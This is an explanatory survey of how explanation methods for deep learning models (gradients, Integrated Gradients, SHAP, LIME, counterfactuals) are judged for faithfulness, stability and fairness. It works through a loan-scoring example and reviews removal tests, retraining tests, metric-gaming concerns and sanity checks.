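# Faithfulness, reliability and fairness of explanations for deep learning models

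## What faithfulness, reliability and fairness mean for an explanation

A deep neural network learns from examples to turn an input, such as a loan application or an X-ray image, into an output, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. An explanation is an account of why the network gave that output. Networks do not provide explanations themselves, so researchers have developed explanation methods, which take a model and an input and return a list of influential features, a simpler model, a change to the input that would reverse the decision, or text.

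An explanation is faithful to the degree that it correctly identifies what the model used. It is reliable if it stays largely the same when someone runs the method again, alters the input slightly or retrains the model. Fairness matters both because people use explanations to look for discrimination in a model and because the explanations themselves may be better for some groups than for others. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others.

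### Why the weights do not explain the decision

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. In a model with one layer and no nonlinear function, each weight has a plain meaning. For example, a weight of 3 on income adds 3 points to any applicant's score for each extra unit of income. With several layers, a weight no longer has such a fixed meaning, because its effect depends on the values passing through the rest of the network.

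Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, judged the internal state of even a small network hard to convey. They trained the network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. It had two hidden layers of 20 units each, and so hundreds of weights. Larger models have millions of interacting variables.

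A network with more parameters than it needs may also compute the same function under two different sets of weights, and training may arrive at either (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*). For example, two banks could run networks that agree on every applicant but have almost entirely different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, conclude that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler approximation. A post-hoc explanation is such an approximation, computed after training, and by design it omits some detail of the model.

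### One loan score under several methods

Suppose a lender's model computes the score

$$f(a,b) = 3a + b + 2ab,$$

where *a* is income and *b* is savings, both counted from the average applicant. The average applicant, (0,0), scores 0. An applicant at (1,1) scores 6. The term 2*ab* is an interaction: income is worth more to someone who also has savings. A deep network may contain a great many interactions, but one is enough to make explanation methods disagree, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show with the even smaller function $x_1x_2$.

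Most of the methods below produce attributions, which are numbers that show how much each feature contributed to one output. The most direct method uses the gradient, the rate at which the score rises when one feature rises a little and the other stays fixed. This rate is 3 + 2*b* for income and 1 + 2*a* for savings, so at (1,1) the rates are 5 and 3. Multiplying each rate by the feature's value ("gradient times input") again gives 5 and 3. These attributions add up to 8, although the score is only 6, because each one includes the whole interaction between income and savings.

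Gradients do worse where a function levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a network with a single feature whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, the reference input, to the actual input $x$:

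$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

On the line from the average applicant to (1,1), both features equal *t*, so the rate is 3 + 2*t* for income and 1 + 2*t* for savings. Over the line, these rates average 4 and 2, which sum to 6, the applicant's score minus the baseline score. This property is called completeness.

SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, arrives at the same numbers from game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players; here the features are the players and the score is the payoff. If *F* is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in *S* are known, feature *i* receives

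$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The factorials weight a feature's contributions so that the result is their average over all the orders in which features can be added. Income raises the score by 3 (from 0 to 3) if it is added first and by 5 (from 1 to 6) if it is added after savings, so its average contribution is 4. Savings add 1 if they come first and 3 if they come after income, an average of 2.

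Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree in this example, but they can differ. For the function min($x_1$, $x_2$) at (1,3), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either method is somewhat subjective.

Shapley values also depend on how unknown features are treated. The calculation above set them to their average. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features, but often approximate it by treating features as independent. The difference matters when features are correlated. If savings matched income exactly in all the lender's records, knowing one would mean knowing both, and the conditional expectation would split the credit evenly between them, even though the formula gives income on its own three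 times the weight of savings.

A cruder procedure sets one feature at a time back to its average and measures how far the score falls. Resetting income lowers the score from 6 to 1, and resetting savings lowers it from 6 to 3, so their attributions are 5 and 3. Researchers also use this kind of feature removal to test other explanations.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a surrogate model: a simple model that imitates the complex one. It makes altered copies of the input with randomly chosen features switched off, runs the network on each, and fits a small linear model *g* to the results by minimising

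$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between *g* and the network, $\pi_x$ gives copies close to the original more weight, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The loan example has only four distinct copies, with scores 0, 3, 1 and 6. If all four count equally, the best fit has weights of 4 for income and 2 for savings, and misses every score by half a point. If nearby copies count far more than distant ones, the weights approach 5 and 3, and the surrogate is off by two points for the average applicant. The user can therefore move LIME from one of the earlier answers to the other by changing a single setting. Other surrogates, such as decision trees, approximate a network across a whole dataset.

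A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the case of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. Their method searches for a nearby input $x'$ with the desired output $y'$ by minimising

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x'),$$

where *d* measures the distance from the real applicant and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. If the lender's cut-off is 9, the applicant at (1,1) could reach it by raising income to 1.6 or savings to 2. The income change is smaller in these units. But Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much the feature varies across people, and if savings vary twice as much as incomes, the savings change becomes the smaller of the two.

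Finally, a language model can write out reasons in ordinary sentences. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses an early form, in which a separate text generator learns from explanations written by people. This training favours text that sounds right to people, but it does not guarantee that the text matches the computation. The same doubt applies when a model explains its own answer, because the stated reasons are just more output. "Income mattered most" may be true of the loan score, but no formula connects the sentence to the score the way completeness connects 4 and 2 to 6.

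### Faithful to which question?

None of the loan figures contains an arithmetical mistake. They differ because they answer different questions.

| Method | Income | Savings | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, baseline (0,0) | 4 | 2 | How should the 6 points above the average applicant be divided? |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 3 | How fast does the score change here, scaled by each feature's size? |
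| Removing one feature at a time | 5 | 3 | How far would the score fall if only this feature were average? |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, baseline (1,0) | 0 | 3 | What separates this applicant from one with the same income and average savings? |

The last row uses the same model, applicant and two methods as the first, but income gets none of the credit instead of most of it. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, so anyone who reports an attribution should also report its assumptions. "Income contributed 4 points" is a faithful account of income's share of the difference from the average applicant, but it is off by one point as a prediction of how much the applicant would lose without the income.

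Once someone has chosen a question, the model determines the correct answer, so faithfulness is still not a matter of taste. An explanation that assigned 1 to income and 5 to savings would also add up to 6, but it would be wrong for every question in the table.

### Faithfulness and the properties people confuse with it

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing about it would make the judge doubt it.

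They also argue that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

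Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so they expect a search to find counterexamples to every method. They therefore propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the same graded view and says that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness and measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's, for instance as the share of cases in which both reach the same decision. High fidelity is some evidence of faithfulness, but a surrogate can match the model's outputs without computing them in the same way. Suppose again that savings equal income for everyone in the records. The loan score is then 4*b* + 2*b*² for every applicant, and a surrogate that uses savings alone reproduces it perfectly while leaving out income.

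Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, or when someone retrains the model. An explanation can be stable in one of these senses but not the other, so a claim of stability has to specify which. Researchers often treat instability as a sign of unfaithfulness because they assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, but it may not. In the loan formula, the gradient for income is 3 + 2*b*, so a faithful account of it has to change as savings change. A method that returned 4 and 2 for everybody would be perfectly stable but wrong in most cases.

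Consistency here means how little an explanation changes when the same method runs again on the same input and model. LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, so two runs can differ, though Ribeiro and colleagues consider it fairly robust to this noise. Researchers use these terms differently. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" used for the same property, and Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for a rule about how attributions should respond when a model changes.

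### Two questions about fairness

Measures of fairness compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity on which the law or a fairness criterion forbids unequal treatment. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ stand for an approved loan, *A* for the applicant's group, and $Y=1$ for someone who would repay. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates:

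$$E[\hat{Y}\mid A=1] - E[\hat{Y}\mid A=0].$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could close this gap by approving good risks in one group and bad risks in the other. Their alternative, equalised odds, compares only people with the same true outcome:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1, Y=y), \qquad y\in\{0,1\}.$$

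Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another would repay a loan, and a lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. The approvals satisfy equalised odds, but the demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points.

Dropping the protected attribute from the data does not solve the problem, because other features can act as proxies for it. Neither measure captures how the model reached a decision, either. Hardt and colleagues prove that different mechanisms, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group. Both get the loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them, which approval rates would not show.

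People therefore hope that an explanation can reveal an unfair model. After Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two recorded values in their law-school network, the counterfactuals for black students changed race to white, which exposed the model's dependence on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, so a white student's explanation would not have revealed this dependence. Wachter and colleagues expect statistics over many decisions to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do.

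Whether explanations are equally good for all groups is a separate question, and it arises even when the model is fair. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure it with fidelity gaps, differences in how well a surrogate imitates the model for different groups. They also prove a link between the two questions. Write the surrogate's output as the model's output plus an error. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

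$$\text{gap}_{\text{surrogate}} - \text{gap}_{\text{model}} = \text{mean error}_{A=1} - \text{mean error}_{A=0},$$

where "gap" is the demographic parity gap. The errors here have signs, and that matters. Take a model that approves 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in the other. A surrogate that wrongly refuses 10 people in the first group and wrongly approves 10 in the second shows 40 approvals in each. It agrees with the model in 90% of cases for both groups, so a comparison of agreement rates finds nothing amiss, and the 20-point gap has vanished from view.

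### What a doctor, an applicant and a regulator need

In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and a doctor must decide whether to rely on the prediction. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge, but the comparison helps only if the list is faithful to the model for this patient. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. If a model had learned this correlation, a faithful explanation would include the ID number, while a merely plausible one would leave it out.

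According to Wachter and colleagues, an explanation should help a rejected applicant understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change. Attributions of 4 and 2 do little to show the applicant what to change. "Raise your savings to 2" is more helpful, if it is true and the lender doesn't retrain the model before the next application. Subhash and colleagues note that a list of changes for an applicant should contain no false entries, but a scientist looking for leads in a model of proteins can weed out false entries and would be more concerned about omissions.

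A regulator asks how a lender treats whole groups, but an explanation that is right about one applicant may not apply to the next. The lender also usually chooses the method and the baseline. If income were a proxy for ethnicity, a lender could choose the baseline (1,0) and report, with correct arithmetic, that income contributed nothing to the score.

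## Tests that remove or change what an explanation calls important

If a model relies on income, removing income from its input should change its output a lot. Most tests of faithfulness are based on this idea. The tester removes what an explanation marks as important and records how the output changes, so these tests don't need a list of correct explanations.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In the most common version, the tester ranks the input features by how important the explanation says they are. Starting with the most important, the tester replaces them one at a time with a neutral value, such as grey or the average, and runs the model after each replacement until none of the original input remains. The recorded outputs form a deletion curve. If the explanation is faithful, the first features replaced are the ones the model relies on most, so the curve drops early and the area under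 it is small.

Suppose an image classifier uses four regions, A to D, and gives the right class a probability of 0.9. One explanation ranks the regions A, B, C, D, and as they disappear in that order the output goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A rival explanation ranks them D, C, B, A, and the output goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each removal takes up a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area under the first curve is

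$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.9}{2}+0.5+0.3+0.2+\frac{0.1}{2}\right)=0.375.$$

The same sum for the rival explanation gives 0.55, so the explanation that ranks A first scores better. A tester would repeat this over many images and average the areas, though an average can hide poor scores for one group of people.

An insertion curve instead starts with all four regions blanked out and restores them in order of importance, so a larger area under the curve is better. Restoring A, B, C and D in that order raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives an area of 0.55. The rival gets 0.375. The two tests agree here, but they can disagree in other cases.

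For text, DeYoung and colleagues (2020) defined two related scores in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that mark the words behind their answers. If *r* is the marked part of the input *x*, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the marked part is removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when only the marked part is kept, so lower is better, despite the name. In the four-region example, marking A and B gives a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Marking C and D gives 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", marking only one of them may score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. Marking the whole text scores well on both but explains nothing, so the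 length of *r* has to be fixed in advance. For explanations that give every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

A deletion curve depends only on the order in which features are removed. In the loan example of the previous section, removing income first takes the score from 6 to 1 to 0, while removing savings first takes it from 6 to 3 to 0. Integrated Gradients gave income 4 and savings 2, and gradient times input gave them 5 and 3. Both methods rank income first, so they get the same deletion score.

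Other tests also use the sizes of the attributions. They remove groups of features, add up the attributions in each group, and correlate the sums with the falls in output. Removing income, savings or both lowers the loan score by 5, 3 or 6. The corresponding sums are 4, 2 and 6 for Integrated Gradients (a correlation of 0.98) and 5, 3 and 8 for gradient times input (0.95). But which method looks better depends on what the tester removes. If the tester removes only one feature at a time and checks how closely the numbers match, gradient times input is exactly right and Integrated Gradients is off by one point each time.

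### The trouble with damaged inputs

An X-ray with a grid of grey squares on it resembles nothing in the network's training data. If the output drops, the cause may be the lost evidence or just the unfamiliar image. The same problem arises with tabular data. If everyone with a high income in the lender's records also had high savings, an applicant with a high income and average savings is unlike any in the training data, and training did little to constrain the network's score for that applicant.

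Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, describe how hard it is to tell whether a test has measured what it should or only the model's reaction to unfamiliar input. A replacement value may also change the input too little. Setting pixels to zero can work for ordinary photographs, but in an image with a black background, the "removed" pixels may look the same as before.

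Hooker and colleagues (2019) tested explanations with a procedure they named ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the pixels that an explanation ranked highest with a constant value in every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy is more likely to come from lost information than from unfamiliar images. They repeated this on three large image datasets, removing 10 to 90% of the pixels. Several popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only some methods that combine many noisy copies of an explanation did better than random. The experiment also showed that images contain a lot of redundant information. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a network trained with a random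 10% of the pixels left in still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 77% with all of them.

Redundancy between features makes ROAR a weaker test of faithfulness. Suppose the original loan network used income and ignored savings, and the two always match. After income is removed, the retrained network would learn to use savings and stay accurate, so an explanation that correctly named income as important would look wrong. ROAR measures whether the chosen features held information that the rest of the input lacked, and it does so on a retrained network, not the one that made the decision.

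Rong and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. For example, a network can still recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole harder to detect. It needs no retraining and uses up to 99% less computation than ROAR. They also reported that using ROAD made different removal tests agree more often. This is encouraging, but the agreement could also come from a shared bias.

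Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, is a compromise between fully retraining a network and not retraining it at all. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a network on masked inputs before the test begins. It reports that this greatly reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs and judges explanation quality better than earlier measures on several kinds of data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model that already has a special symbol for a hidden word, on text with many hidden words. This did not lower its performance on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that inputs with hidden words were no longer unusual for it.

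If fine-tuning produces a copy used only for testing, the score applies only to the copy, and someone still has to show that the original works in the same way. Deploying the fine-tuned model itself avoids this problem, but the organisation must plan for the test before deployment, which doesn't help an outside auditor who is given a finished model.

### Choosing the settings that favour a method

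Testers who accept the principle of removal still have many choices to make. Wickstrøm and colleagues list four for images: how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, how to turn the curve into one number, and how to rescale attributions from different methods. Three reasonable options for each would make 81 versions of the test. Researchers can't show which version is right because they don't know the correct explanation, so they usually follow an earlier paper.

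Wickstrøm and colleagues show what this freedom allows with three methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Saliency uses the size of the gradient at each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a surrogate to altered copies of the input. The two columns differ only in what replaces the removed pixels. Lower scores are better.

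| Method | Random noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP ranks last when the replacement is noise and first when it is blurring. Both replacements are common in published work, so a researcher who prefers LRP could report only the blurring results without breaking any rule.

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as a form of attack and search for the most favourable setting directly. If $F_a(e)$ is the score of explanation *e* under setting *a*, with higher scores better, and *A* is the set of settings that a reader would accept, the attacker who wants method *m* to win solves

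$$\max_{a\in A}\; F_a(e_m)-\sum_{m'\neq m}F_a(e_{m'}).$$

The first term raises the favoured method and the second lowers its rivals. The search changed the outcome substantially across several datasets, models and explanation methods. The proposed defence is to rank the methods under many settings instead of one. This makes it harder to pick a favourable setting, though somebody must still decide which settings belong in *A*.

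Honest researchers face the same problem. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) notes that studies use different metrics, which makes their results hard to compare, and Sarpong and Commey cite evaluations that found different methods most faithful on the same benchmarks. A table of faithfulness scores therefore means little unless the researchers chose the settings before they saw the results, or show that the methods rank the same under other reasonable settings.

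### DeepFaith: training an explainer on the tests

When tests disagree, one response is to build a method that does well on all of them. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce attributions for another network. They collected explanations from 14 existing methods for images and eight for text and tables, scored each explanation on ten faithfulness metrics, and discarded any in roughly the worst 13 to 22% on any metric. They trained the new network to imitate the remaining explanations and to make its attributions correlate with the drop in the explained network's output when groups of features are removed.

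They then ranked DeepFaith against the existing methods on the same ten metrics and averaged the ranks. It came first, or joint first, on all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The inputs were new to the explainer, so it did more than memorise. The detailed scores are less tidy than the headline. These are some of them for a network that classifies retinal scans, where DeepFaith had 14 rivals:

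| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average rank on ten metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 0.217 | 0.897 | 0.356 | 3.4 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.018 | 0.928 | 0.314 | 4.2 |
| Score-CAM | 0.479 | 0.154 | 0.399 | 7.0 |
| LRP | −0.010 | 0.944 | 0.589 | 12.0 |

Faithfulness correlation compares summed attributions with falls in output over groups of features. Monotonicity correlation makes a similar comparison along a fixed series of removals, but uses how much the output varies. Despite the metrics' similar names, Score-CAM, a heatmap method for image networks, is the best of 15 methods on one and the worst on the other. DeepFaith ranks best overall, although it is the best on only one of the ten metrics, insertion, while Kernel SHAP is the best on four. DeepFaith's average rank is good because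 it seldom does badly. That may be useful, but someone who cared about deletion would pick Kernel SHAP in these results.

Guo and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to treat the metrics as one goal. They prove that if an attribution correlates as well as possible with the falls in output for *every* collection of feature groups, its ranking is also optimal for deletion, insertion and the other metrics. Such an attribution will often not exist, because duplicated information is common in real data. Suppose features B and C are near-duplicates and A is a minor feature. Removing A lowers the output by 0.1, while removing B alone changes nothing, because C still carries the information. So A needs a higher score than B. But removing B and C together lowers the output by 0.5, while removing A and C lowers it by only 0.1. The scores of B and C must therefore add up to more than those of A and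 C, which requires B to have a higher score than A and contradicts the first requirement.

On a small dataset of wholesale customers, DeepFaith ranked first of nine methods on nine metrics. Its faithfulness correlation was 0.961, close to the optimum, yet it ranked last on deletion.

Some of the comparisons also look unfair to the existing methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP were given only 10 altered copies of each input, which is very few for images that the explainer divides into 196 patches. On a health survey, where the model predicts people's age group, all eight existing methods got the same deletion score of 0.875, against 0.031 for DeepFaith. Guo and colleagues suggest that the existing methods are too complex for such a simple model, but the identical scores could equally be due to something in the set-up. The detailed table for one ImageNet task repeats the numbers from a retinal-scan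 task, apparently by mistake, so readers cannot check the ImageNet result.

DeepFaith's win shows that a network can learn to score well on these ten metrics at once, which was not obvious. It is weak evidence that the explanations are more faithful, because the same metrics were used to select the training examples, and one of them was almost the training goal. A convincing test would use criteria that played no part in the training. Once trained, DeepFaith also explains new inputs without using the model, so it has no way to detect when the model treats an input unusually.

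### When completeness becomes a score

A method can also score well on a metric without being optimized for it, because of how the method is defined. Integrated Gradients and SHAP always satisfy completeness, apart from numerical error. Sarpong and Commey point out that this is a theorem about the method and does not depend on any dataset. Scoring these methods by how well their attributions add up therefore tests only whether the software works.

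In the loan example, removing one feature at a time gave 5 and 3, which sum to 8 instead of 6. This result would lose points on a completeness score, although 5 and 3 are exactly what the applicant would lose by having average income or average savings. A method that gave all 6 points to one randomly chosen feature would get a perfect score.

In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) measured whether the contributions an explanation assigns to features add up to the model's output, and whether they match the true contributions. They trained networks on data from their own formula, so they knew what each feature contributed. The formula added the absolute value of one feature, the cube of a second, the exponential of a third and a sine function of a fourth, plus a little noise. A fifth feature had no effect. Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients both got a perfect score of 1.000 for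 adding up to the model's output. NObSP, which describes each feature's effect as a curve and leaves interactions out of the sum, scored 0.975. NObSP scored highest for recovering the five true contributions, with 0.989, compared with 0.966 for Kernel SHAP and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients.

The second comparison is also biased, because a formula without interactions favors a method that ignores interactions. Caicedo and colleagues then used nine ordinary datasets to compare attributions with the effect of resetting each feature to its baseline. Integrated Gradients came first or tied for first on all nine. The researchers expected this because Integrated Gradients also measures contributions from a baseline, and they say that no single metric is neutral between families of methods.

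### Intervening inside the network

The tests described so far all change the input, but another approach changes the network's internal state while it runs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used this approach on GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model with 124 million parameters.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. A single number rarely has one clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They call each item a feature and hope it stands for one recognisable thing, such as praise. The dictionary in this study had 32,768 features and described the lists at the model's seventh layer.

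Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, known as probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to attribute the probes' predictions to the features. To check the attributions, they steered the language model by raising one feature by a set amount, let the remaining layers run, and recorded the change in how likely "wonderful" was relative to "awful" as the next word. To limit the risk of an unnatural internal state, they chose the smallest increase that had a measurable effect in a trial run.

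The researchers steered the 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. The rank correlation between the size of the SHAP values and the size of the steering effects was 0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for the probe with a hidden layer. Both correlations are statistically significant but weak. For direction, meaning whether a feature pushes towards "wonderful" or "awful", the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither differed significantly from zero. The attribution methods agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.42 to 0.80 for the probe with a hidden layer, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right about the language model.

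The SHAP values in this test failed on direction partly because they are averages over 2,000 reviews. For the linear probe, each average equals the probe's weight on a feature times the difference between the feature's mean in those reviews and its mean in 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference should be near zero and its sign mostly due to chance. The probe's raw weights, which are not averaged over reviews, predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41. Attributions for single reviews also predicted direction better than the averages did, although their correlations with the effect of switching features off stayed below 0.15.

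SHAP explained the probes, while the steering interventions tested the language model. For the linear probe the SHAP values are exact, so the weak correlation on size cannot come from an error in computing them. It more likely arises because the probe and the language model use the features differently. The study is therefore stronger evidence against treating an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the underlying model than it is against SHAP itself.

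These results are fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 features, none of 150 tests stayed significant after correction for multiple testing. However, 20 features are too few to detect a weak effect, and the linear probe's average correlation on size was 0.264, almost the same as before. It is not known whether any of this holds for larger models.

They also edited the text itself, so that they knew where the change came from. When they added a short phrase of praise or blame to a neutral sentence, SHAP values scored 0.79 at identifying the features that had changed, where guessing scores 0.5. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.52, even though the language model's preference moved in the right direction in 77% of cases. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If so, switching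 off any one feature may have no visible effect, even though the features together produce one.

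## Tests against a known correct answer

Nobody can show which settings of a removal test are right, because nobody knows what the network used. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the data, the labels or even the weights so that they know in advance what a faithful explanation has to contain. They then check whether a method produces it. The drawback is that they are testing the method on a network that nobody needs explained.

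### Scrambling the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and after each step recomputed the heatmap, which shows each pixel's attribution. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

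Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

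For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the old and new signed heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When the heatmaps used absolute values, the correlation stayed high and the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so parts of the photograph appear in the heatmap whatever the weights are.

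*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the check also depends on the task. It used images with two objects, where the label depended on only one. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so its earlier failure may have been partly due to the images.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises the more basic objection that the check rewards noise. Two heatmaps of random noise are unrelated, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

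Randomising a layer also changes the network less than one might expect. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when one group of units in the last intact layer is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit in the randomised layer above. The image regions that excite the intact layers therefore tend to stay important. In one network with connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should also have stayed similar.

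Binder and colleagues ran a removal test that replaced image patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, the opposite of the scrambling result. They recommend using the scrambling check only as a pass-or-fail test. That seems right, because a heatmap that stays the same when the whole network is randomized cannot show what the network learned, but a method whose heatmap changes more is not necessarily more faithful.

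### Planting a cue

A stricter test gives the network a known reason for its decisions. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. Its patients have cancer more often than those of a general hospital, so a network trained on images from both could learn to predict cancer from the stamp. But the network could also ignore the stamp and use the medical evidence, and then an explanation that left out the stamp would be right. Zhou and colleagues fault earlier benchmarks for overlooking this second possibility. Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), for example, assumed that a network would use an object because it matched the label.

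Their solution is to spoil the labels. They keep each label with probability *r*, flip it otherwise, and then add the cue according to the new label. A model that ignores the cue cannot expect an accuracy above

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r).$$

If *r* is 0.8, a model can be at most 80% accurate without the cue, so one with 95% accuracy on a large test set must be using it. If *r* is 0.5, the original image gives no information about the label, and the cue is the only evidence.

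Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with *r* = 0.5. The cue was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy per cent of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random heatmap. Methods often found a watermark when it was present but did worse when the decision was based on its absence. None reliably found faint cues, which people most need help finding.

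This score may be somewhat harsh because it sums the absolute attributions of all pixels. Weak noise across a large background can outweigh a bright patch on the watermark, even if a person would notice the patch immediately.

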